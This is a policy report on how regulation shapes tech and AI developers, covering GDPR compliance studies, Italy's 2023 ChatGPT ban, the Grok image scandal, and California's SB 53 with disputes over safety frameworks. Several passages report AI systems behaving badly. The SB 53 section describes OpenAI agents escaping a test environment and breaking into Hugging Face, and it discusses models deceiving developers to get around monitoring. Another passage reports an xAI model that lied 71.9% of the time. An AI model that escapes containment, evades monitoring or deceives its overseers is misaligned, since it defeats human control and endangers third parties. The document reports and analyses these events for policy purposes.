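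Concentration can help privacy because fewer companies receive the data, but it can also harm privacy because each remaining company may learn more about the same people. Hoofnagle and colleagues expected the law to favour companies with a direct relationship to consumers over advertising firms that track people across other companies' websites. A company such as Google has both kinds of business, so the law can restrict one part of it while weakening its competitors.

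### What managers say changed

Cloud records can show that a company stored less data, but not who argued for doing so or why the company agreed. About three years after the GDPR took effect, Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2021) interviewed 14 senior executives at six companies in the UK and Ireland for *It may be a pain in the backside but*. The executives worked in areas such as finance, marketing, law and technology.

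People at the companies said that the threat of fines had focused attention on privacy and had created powerful new groups of staff whose job was to argue for compliance. Some companies had replaced old computer systems, improved their security, or cleaned up their customer databases. A few used compliance to show customers that they could be trusted, so the reputation channel influenced them through the prospect of gaining trust rather than the threat of losing it.

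The new internal advocates may matter more than the new systems. The GDPR requires some companies to appoint a data protection officer and makes that officer hard to dismiss. Hoofnagle and colleagues expected these officers to make violations harder to hide, because their duties include documenting what the company does with data. An officer can therefore make a penalty more likely.

The executives complained that the law made it harder to develop new business and to share information within the company, and that the small companies found it overwhelming. They also said that angry customers and former employees took revenge by using their right to request their data, since answering a request takes time.

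Fourteen people at six companies are too few to show how common these changes are, and executives have a reason to describe their companies as careful. But some of what they said went against their interests or feelings, and people who resent a law's bureaucracy are more believable when they say it made their company handle data better.

The emphasis on fines is somewhat surprising because most fines have been small. Managers may be reacting to the maximum fine of 4% of global turnover and to news stories about Meta rather than calculating an expected penalty. Buckley and colleagues recommend that regulators keep using news of fines to maintain discipline. This could work for years, but the effect could also fade as companies learn how rarely businesses like theirs receive large fines.

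### Vague rules and regulators' budgets

Each German state has its own data protection authority. They all enforce the GDPR, but their 2018 budgets ranged from less than €0.25 per resident to more than €1.50, so Germany offers a natural test of how much the regulator matters.

Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, used this variation to study the rule that companies must explain their data practices in "clear and plain language." They collected 585,329 privacy policies from 75,683 German companies between 2014 and 2021, counting each company's policy once per quarter. To measure how easy the policies were to read, they used a standard formula for German:

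score = 180 − average words per sentence − 58.5 × average syllables per word

A higher readability score means an easier text, and anything below 50 counts as difficult. The average privacy policy scored about 36 before the GDPR and 3% to 4% less afterwards. The German text of the GDPR itself scores below 9. Two-thirds of the 33 readability measures the researchers tried showed a decline. Fewer than 30% of the privacy policies would have met the standard that Texas sets for insurance contracts.

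The policies got harder to read partly because the law required them to contain more. They became two to three times as long, and the volume of required disclosures tripled or quadrupled. A regulator can quickly check whether a policy names a contact person or states how long the company keeps data. Judging whether the language is plain takes more effort, and the company can dispute the judgment.

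*Regulatory Compliance With Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024), the longer paper on the same data, found that bigger regulator budgets went with better compliance on readability but made no difference to disclosure. This is what one would expect if companies think about enforcement. They would follow the easily checked disclosure rule everywhere, but put effort into the vague readability rule only where the regulator can afford to check it. Companies in industries that had attracted more attention from the UK's privacy regulator also did better on readability.

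Readability fell in all sixteen states, so a better-funded regulator at most limited the decline. The link with budgets comes from the researchers' fuller statistical analysis and isn't obvious from a simple ranking of the states. Readability fell most in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, in the north-east, where authorities tend to have more money, and least in Rhineland-Palatinate, in the south-west, where they tend to have less.

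If the finding is right, it matters for any safety law that uses words like "adequate" or "reasonable." A developer can meet the easily checked requirements by publishing a long document on time. It is much harder to check whether its safeguards are any good, and companies may give them less attention if they know the regulator lacks the staff to do so.

### Whether people got more privacy

A company can spend a lot on GDPR compliance without protecting anyone. Motoki and Pinto found that US companies exposed to the GDPR increased their investment more than other companies did, but the money could have gone into useful security or into paperwork. Companies also responded to the law by writing longer privacy policies, which are probably worse for readers.

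Storing less data is closer to the goal, because thieves can't steal data that a company doesn't have. But the cloud records show only how much data a company stores, not how sensitive it is. Deleting a large archive of machine readings would reduce storage a lot without protecting anyone, while deleting a short list of patients' diagnoses would protect those patients but barely reduce storage. Counting the tracking tools on a website has the same weakness, since the remaining tools may be the ones that collect the most data.

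People also disagree about what would count as an improvement. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that the GDPR made targeted marketing more effective. Someone who wants companies to know less about people will see this as a failure. But the GDPR also aims to give people control over their data, and more effective marketing is compatible with that aim if people freely agreed to be targeted.

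*GDPR: Is it worth it?* (Buckley, Caulfield and Becker, 2024) reports two surveys, of 273 and 102 UK workers who had been at the same company since before the GDPR. The workers had noticed concrete changes in how their employers handled data, and they thought the law was good for privacy and for the company. They could see things that customers can't, but they were judging their own work and could only guess what other companies did with their data.

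Data breaches are a better measure because they harm people directly. Exposed US companies became less likely to report a breach after the GDPR, and Motoki and Pinto estimate that this kept up to 34 million records from leaking. They value the savings to companies at $205 million to $561 million a year. Boroomand and colleagues also found fewer breaches.

Both are limited because researchers can count only the breaches they hear about. The GDPR requires companies to report serious breaches to a regulator within 72 hours of discovery, which should have made reports more common. A decline despite this duty suggests that security improved. But the law also made admitting a breach more expensive, so some companies may have looked less hard for breaches or kept quiet about them. In Europe, meanwhile, DLA Piper counted an average of 443 breach notifications a day in the latest year, up 22% from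 the year before. Either more attacks or more honest reporting could explain the increase.

Researchers can avoid this problem by counting harm to people instead of reports from companies. Ford and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti examined US state laws that required companies to tell people about breaches. Identity theft fell by about 6% on average after states adopted these laws. The laws worked partly by warning victims, who could then protect themselves even if the company changed nothing.

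## ChatGPT in Italy and Grok's image tool

Studies of the GDPR cover tens of thousands of companies but reveal little about frontier developers. The law's most visible effect on one of them came in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks. Nearly three years later, regulators confronted xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and X, his social network, because people were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of strangers so that they appeared undressed. Millions of people were already using both products, so governments could threaten to take a market away from each company.

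### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen other people's names and email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. Press reports about the bug prompted Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation that soon went well beyond it.

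Ten days later the Garante's president issued an emergency order. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the order's four findings. OpenAI hadn't told people what it did with their data. It had no proper legal basis for collecting the data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people, which made the data inaccurate. OpenAI also didn't check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13. The Garante considered these breaches of five GDPR articles.

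The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked Italian users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

OpenAI's top managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April and asked it in writing over the next two days to lift the ban. The reply was the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), an order with nine measures. The Garante would suspend the ban once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, for which it set a deadline of 30 April. OpenAI reported back on 28 April, and ChatGPT returned that day. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision that fined the company, records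 what OpenAI said it had done:

| What the Garante ordered | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to people how it uses their data for training | Published a privacy policy and help pages about training |
| Let people object to the use of data it got from others | Gave Europeans a form for objecting and requesting deletion |
| Let people correct false statements about themselves, or delete the data if correction is impossible | Continued researching correction, and took requests by email or through the same form |
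| Show users the notice before they register | Linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Switched to "legitimate interest" |
| Let users opt out of training on their own data | Added an opt-out form |
| Ask all users their age | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |

The order almost certainly caused these changes. They match its conditions one by one, and OpenAI made them two days before the deadline. Embarrassment over a bug in the chat history wouldn't explain why OpenAI added a date-of-birth form.

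OpenAI's changes also reached people the Garante had no power to protect. The Garante's order covered people connecting from Italy, but ANSA (2023) quotes the authority as saying that OpenAI had given more information to people across Europe and, in some cases, outside it. Making the changes more widely may have been cheaper than building an Italian version. OpenAI also had reason to expect similar demands elsewhere, because authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany were opening investigations.

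Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) goes further and credits the regulators with pushing OpenAI to establish a presence in Europe, which it says would never have happened voluntarily. The dates don't fit this claim very well. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later ruled on the fine, OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban.

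### After access returned

The last two measures had later deadlines, and OpenAI didn't have to complete them before ChatGPT could return. They went less smoothly.

One was a public information campaign, due by 15 May, whose content OpenAI had to agree with the Garante in advance. On that day OpenAI reported a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, notices in two newspapers, a web page and plans for an educational video. The Garante strongly objected that OpenAI had not consulted it. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages as well, but the Garante found that the newspaper and television plans fell short of its expectations and refused to let the campaign use its logo.

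The other measure was a real age check. In May OpenAI sent the Garante a list of possible methods, including Italy's digital identity system and credit cards, and pointed out that Europe had no agreed position on age checks. The Garante told it to choose one by September. On 29 September OpenAI said it would use Yoti, an outside company that checks identity documents or estimates a person's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years.

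OpenAI may have felt less urgency once Italians could use ChatGPT again, although the Garante had reserved the right to take further urgent action. Both tasks were also harder than adding a form to a website.

### A fine that didn't survive

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and decided on a €15 million fine that November. Its reasons included the missing legal basis, the lack of age checks, OpenAI's failure to notify it of the March 2023 breach, and the unsatisfactory campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

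In March 2025 the Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's whole decision. The judge ruled on only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds for its challenge, that the Garante had no power to impose the fine.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose activities affect several EU countries deals mainly with a lead authority, the one in the country where it has its main office. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, and it sent Ireland the files on those still continuing. The judge rejected this distinction and held that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has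 already been made. She relied on a 2019 opinion from the board of European data protection authorities, and split the legal costs because the question was new.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, presumes that the Irish authority will take up the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, doubts that it can, because Ireland's jurisdiction over OpenAI comes from an office that wasn't yet recognised at the time. If the critique is right, nobody can fine OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT, and if the law firm is right, the Irish authority still can, but years later. Either way, the expected penalty is lower for a company that launches in Europe before opening an office there.

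The ban led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within 29 days. The Garante took 583 days from the ban to decide on a fine, and the court annulled the fine just under three years after the ban. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch by then.

The ban was fast partly because the president of the Garante imposed it alone, nine days before the board approved it. A fine would have required an investigation and given the company a chance to respond. Without those steps, an emergency ban can hit a company that has done nothing wrong. It also deprives the public of the service, which probably limits how long a regulator can keep it in place.

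OpenAI's lawsuit didn't challenge the 2023 ban. The court also noted that any national authority may still take provisional measures it considers urgent, even if another country's authority is the lead regulator. A frontier developer with an Irish office is therefore better protected from an Italian fine than from another sudden Italian ban.

### Grok in January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to alter it. Many asked for the person to be shown undressed or in a sexual pose, and some of the people pictured were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

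On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also said it would prevent users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

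The European Commission opened its formal investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January, after both restrictions. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation can't have caused the January changes directly, although X could have anticipated it.

The national blocks and Ofcom's investigation can't explain the first restriction either, because they came later. The images were already an international scandal when the first restriction was introduced, and X may have responded to the publicity, the prospect of government action, or both. The second restriction is easier to connect with regulators because it followed two blocks and a formal investigation, and partly depended on what each country's law prohibited. But the publicity had continued too, so the dates can't show how much publicity and regulators each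 contributed.

Apple, Google or a large advertiser could have pressed X as well. An app store can cut off new downloads in many countries at once, so it may be more powerful than any single national regulator. App stores and advertisers can also make threats privately, so outsiders may never learn whether they influenced a decision.

Bad publicity may also do less to deter a company that markets itself as daring. xAI had promoted a "spicy" mode for Grok's video tool. Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She links to a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to increase X's value. If notoriety brings in users, the reputation channel may lead a company to take more risks.

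### What happened after January

The January restrictions don't seem to have solved the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports, citing Reuters, that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said those people hadn't consented. In an October update, Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok. It also said it had found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age, and that X had changed its systems to stop this. Ofcom is now deciding whether X met its legal duties on illegal content.

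The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December, more than ten months after it began. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected to it that X had to assess it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could keep a dangerous feature out of its risk assessments by treating it as a separate service.

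The Commission seldom issues fines under the DSA. It has opened more than a dozen proceedings since April 2023 and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report. One was X, which received a €120 million fine in a separate case. dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) reported in July that the changes X planned after a fine had satisfied the Commission for the time being. The Commission says it aims to improve online services, so the small number of fines doesn't necessarily mean it has achieved little. With so few fines, though, a company can expect years of negotiation before it has to pay anything.

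The scandal also led to an EU ban on AI tools that create nude images of real people without their consent, which took effect in early December. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta at that time how they were protecting users from such tools. These requests could influence developers through the partner channel, because an app store that has to answer for the apps it carries has a reason to demand safeguards from their makers.

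### What changed and what didn't

OpenAI changed its notices, age checks and ways to opt out, while X changed features and age checks. Some of these changes, such as keeping children out of a product or removing an image tool, count as safety decisions.

None of the nine Italian measures required OpenAI to test what its models could do, such as whether they could help a hacker, or to change how it decided when to release a new one. The order addressed only two aspects of training: its legal basis and people's right to object. OpenAI switched its legal basis from its contract with users to legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without asking people first when its reasons outweigh their interests. It could therefore keep training on the same kinds of data, except data from people who objected.

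xAI may have started testing its image tools more carefully before release, but the known changes are limits on what users can do with a finished product. In Vergnolle's account, internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when tens of millions of people used the chatbot each month. A larger team would be a more important change than another filter, but harder for a regulator to confirm from outside.

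Regulators have changed training in other cases. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object and more filtering of personal data. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum rightly cites both cases as successes that required no fine.

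In these cases the alleged offence was using the data, so the obvious remedy was to stop training on it. Neither agreement limited how capable a model could be, so a company could comply fully by training an equally powerful model on other data.

### Why the pressure worked

The harm was visible in both cases, so regulators could establish that something had gone wrong without access to the companies' computers. ChatGPT users saw strangers' chat titles on their own screens, and anyone on X could see an altered photograph and often recognise the person in it. Officials could also test Grok by typing a request. They had more trouble with things outsiders can't observe, such as how X had assessed the risk before the scandal.

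In both cases, the product responsible and the company controlling it were also clear. OpenAI could block access to ChatGPT in Italy, and X could change what Grok's account did for everyone on the platform. Regulators would have had a harder task if the images had come from a model that anyone could download, because no single company could have withdrawn it.

Most of the remedies were quick, and the slower ones had worse results. OpenAI could add an opt-out form in days, but it didn't know how to make ChatGPT reliably correct a false statement about someone. The Garante had anticipated this and accepted deletion instead. Grok's filters posed a similar problem, because it is much easier to announce that a model won't make a certain kind of image than to stop every request that might produce one.

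Finally, a regulator was able and willing to block the product. The Garante may have had more influence over OpenAI in one month than the Commission has had over Grok in ten. The Garante stopped the service first and specified the conditions for restoring it, so OpenAI went without its Italian users for as long as it delayed. A company under a long investigation keeps its users and loses very little by delaying.

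### Narrow fixes and withdrawal

Critics of access threats can point out that it is easy for a company to do only the minimum that will satisfy the regulator, or to leave the market.

There is good evidence for the first. The Fix's *Why ChatGPT is back in Italy* describes the age check for returning users, a green button to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. Children under 13 could click it too. X's first restriction limited a harmful tool to paying subscribers, and part of its second applied only where the law prohibited the images.

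But the green button was what the Garante had asked for at that stage, since its order required OpenAI to screen people by the age they entered. The plan to use Yoti came from a separate demand for an age check that worked. The fixes were narrow partly because the first demands were narrow. A regulator that wants more has to ask for something harder and be able to tell whether the company has done it.

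Withdrawal is more serious because a regulator can't prevent it by writing a better order. OpenAI returned to Italy after a month, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, remains shut out because it didn't engage with the GDPR's requirements, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Its exclusion may protect some Italians' data, but DeepSeek can still train models and release them elsewhere.

Whether a company stays in a market probably depends on how much the market is worth and how burdensome compliance is. Seven small changes were a light burden compared with losing Italy, particularly as other European countries might have followed with bans. If Italy demanded that a developer delay a new model everywhere for six months, the burden would be far greater, and the developer might prefer to launch without Italy. A threatened ban would be more convincing from the whole EU, where a developer has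 much more to lose.

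## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It addresses catastrophic risk, which Italy's order did not, but it gives officials no power to block a model, while Italy's order cut OpenAI off from a market. SB 53 mostly requires developers to provide information.

### Who has to comply

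The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, which may be long before it has anything to sell. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

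SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

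California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out "without meaningful human oversight". A criminal who closely supervises a model as it attacks a power grid could therefore do billions of dollars of damage without creating a catastrophic risk under that definition. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers cyber offence in general.

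### Promises that the state can enforce

A large developer has to publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them, its use of outside testers, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. A developer could arguably cover outside testers by explaining that it seldom uses them.

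But the developer must also "implement" and "comply with" whatever it publishes, so SB 53 largely enforces what each developer has chosen to promise. A developer that promises six weeks of tests for bioweapons risks before every release and stops after five has broken the law. A rival that promises to test "as appropriate" and stops after one week probably hasn't, although its model may be more dangerous.

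Developers can also change the promises in their frameworks. They must review the framework at least once a year, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification. A developer could apparently drop a safeguard and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day they release it. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

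The practice channel is weak here because compliance requires little new work. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and these developers can put the report SB 53 requires inside the technical document they usually publish with a model. Because frameworks were already common, one that appeared in 2026 is poor evidence that SB 53 changed anything. The law more plausibly affects a developer that would otherwise have stopped publishing or never started, since anyone can see on release day whether the report exists.

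### What the state learns in private

Frontier developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The last category requires no injury, but it applies only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

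In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is the best-known case of loss of control so far. SB 53 covers loss of control, but because nobody was physically hurt, OpenAI may have had to report the attack only if its agents had deceived it in the way the law specifies.

OpenAI has asked California to extend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would address the type of incident that embarrassed OpenAI, and it would also make competitors pay for monitoring that OpenAI now has its own reasons to do.

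Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default or on another "reasonable schedule" the developer sets. This is one of the law's more useful provisions, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and no transparency report is due until release.

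These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public won't see them. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but customers and investors can't punish a developer whose name they don't know. The reporting system therefore does little to influence developers through their reputations.

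### Sixteen minutes of revenue

A large developer that violates its own framework, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited false statement may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, according to Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so they have some of the same duties but don't face this penalty.

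Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. That period had 181 days, or 260,640 minutes, so the company took in about $62,500 a minute:

$1,000,000 ÷ $62,500 per minute = 16 minutes

The fine would also be small compared with profit, not just revenue. The developer in the earlier invented example would lose $40 million by delaying its model for six weeks. Even if it were certain to be fined $1 million for releasing early, it would come out $39 million ahead. A court might find several violations in the same release, such as a skipped test, a missing summary and a false claim of compliance, but it would have to find 40 and impose the maximum fine for each to match the cost of waiting.

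The sanction channel is therefore too weak to explain why a profit-minded developer would comply with SB 53. If the law changes such a developer's decisions, it must do so through the other losses that a violation could bring and a higher chance that the violation is discovered.

### False statements and staff who can report

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time.

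This makes a skipped test harder to hide. When the developer releases the model, it has to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework. If it leaves the test out, readers can find the omission by comparing the summary with the framework. If it falsely claims to have done the test, it commits a second violation, which a jury, a customer or a journalist can understand without knowing anything about AI.

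Outsiders may still have no way to tell that the company is lying, but its staff might know. SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk.

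Suppose a company sacks a safety tester a week after she makes such a report. If she shows that the report more likely than not contributed to the sacking, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have sacked her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. An employee can therefore sue over retaliation, even though, as National Law Review notes, private parties can't sue over a developer's breach of the act's safety duties.

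Engineers outside the safety team have some protection too. An older Californian law already covered any employee who reports a breach of a state or federal statute. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own published safety policy might only have broken a promise, but SB 53 made this illegal. Kodama and Chen list such violations among the breaches that staff can now report.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This will make it harder for directors to claim that they didn't know. None of this protects someone who goes to the press. Because the fine is so small, insiders' reports matter mostly because they may lead to lawsuits, lost customers and political trouble.

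### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came within six weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, and its chief executive said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It argued that the framework required extra safeguards against problems such as deception and sabotage for models in this category, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

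*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. According to OpenAI, the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in OpenAI's tests. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

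The company also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and had relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the field in completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

The accusation was public, and Nolan mentions no formal complaint to the state. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No court has decided who was right, but the dispute shows a weakness in enforcing rules that a company writes for itself. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and judged whether the model fell under the exception. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no equivalent for safety frameworks, and its good-faith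 defence could help a developer whose wording was vague.

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project and so is an interested party, describes a similar argument with Google in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On 12 February Google released an update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance." It first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had run additional ones that confirmed the update was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher suspects that the updated mode had already been running on this new model.

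Google may well have done the tests. The dispute is over whether and when it had to publish them. That depends on what counts as a new or substantially modified model, and SB 53 leaves developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide this.

### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53. In its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company had promised to add specified safeguards when a model reached a specified capability, or else pause. Gallagher considers the RSP the strongest commitment any frontier developer had made.

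Shortly before January 2026, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the new law instead of using its detailed but voluntary RSP. The framework was legally binding, but Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the RSP, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

In February 2026 Anthropic also replaced its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with RSP 3.0, which dropped the core promise to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

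Anthropic staff gave two reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." If tests showed that a model was dangerous and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to slow down at great cost while its competitors carried on. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead."

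Karnofsky's reason deserves attention, even though some readers might dismiss it as an excuse for breaking a promise. A strict rule that depends on a measurement gives a company a motive to distort the measurement. If he is right, a softer promise could lead companies to test more honestly, and an honest warning may be more useful than a pause that the company would always find a reason to avoid. But the warning doesn't reduce the danger if the developer carries on as before.

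### Whether enforcement weakens promises

Critics of laws like SB 53 can use Anthropic's two documents to argue that making promises enforceable leads companies to promise less. The argument is sound, at least in theory. Suppose a strict promise would bring a developer $10 million in business from cautious customers, but the developer has a one-in-four chance of later wanting to break it. If breaking it would cost $30 million in lost trust, the expected cost is $7.5 million, so the promise is worth making.

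SB 53's maximum fine raises the cost of breaking the promise to $31 million and the expected cost to $7.75 million, and the developer still makes the promise. But if a breach of the law also brought $20 million in lawsuits and lost contracts, the expected cost would be about $12.75 million, and the developer would choose vaguer words.

This suggests that two common complaints about SB 53 don't fit together very well. If a $1 million fine is too small to stop a developer from breaking a promise, it is also too small to frighten a developer out of making one. Someone who thinks the law has weakened promises has to believe that it has force beyond the fine. (Some companies do avoid any known breach of the law, however cheap, and for them the complaints could both be partly true.)

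Anthropic's compliance framework is the better evidence for the critics. The company wrote it for the law, published it just before the law took effect, and made it thinner than its existing policy. The most plausible reason for writing a second, weaker document is to limit what the state could enforce.

RSP 3.0 is much weaker evidence, even though it attracted more attention. Anthropic had already put its legal duties in the other document, so it didn't need to drop the pause to avoid penalties for breaking its framework. It might have worried that a promise to pause would be misleading if it no longer expected to keep it, and SB 53 forbids misleading statements in any document. But the reasons it gave were about competitors and test results. Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law, that companies would discard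 such policies once they became inconvenient.

Promises that nobody can enforce haven't worked very well either. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty benchmark. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, because, it said, the model was for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%. Releasing the 71.9% model could now violate SB 53, but a company in xAI's position could avoid a violation by raising the threshold, exempting coding models in advance, or delaying the model. Only the delay would be a safety decision, though an exemption would at least warn customers before release.

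Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it paused the general release of its new advanced models. A written commitment is therefore an unreliable guide to a company's behaviour, since the company may do more or less than it promised, and counting the strong words in a framework doesn't measure how much risk the law has removed.

### California sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that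 it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

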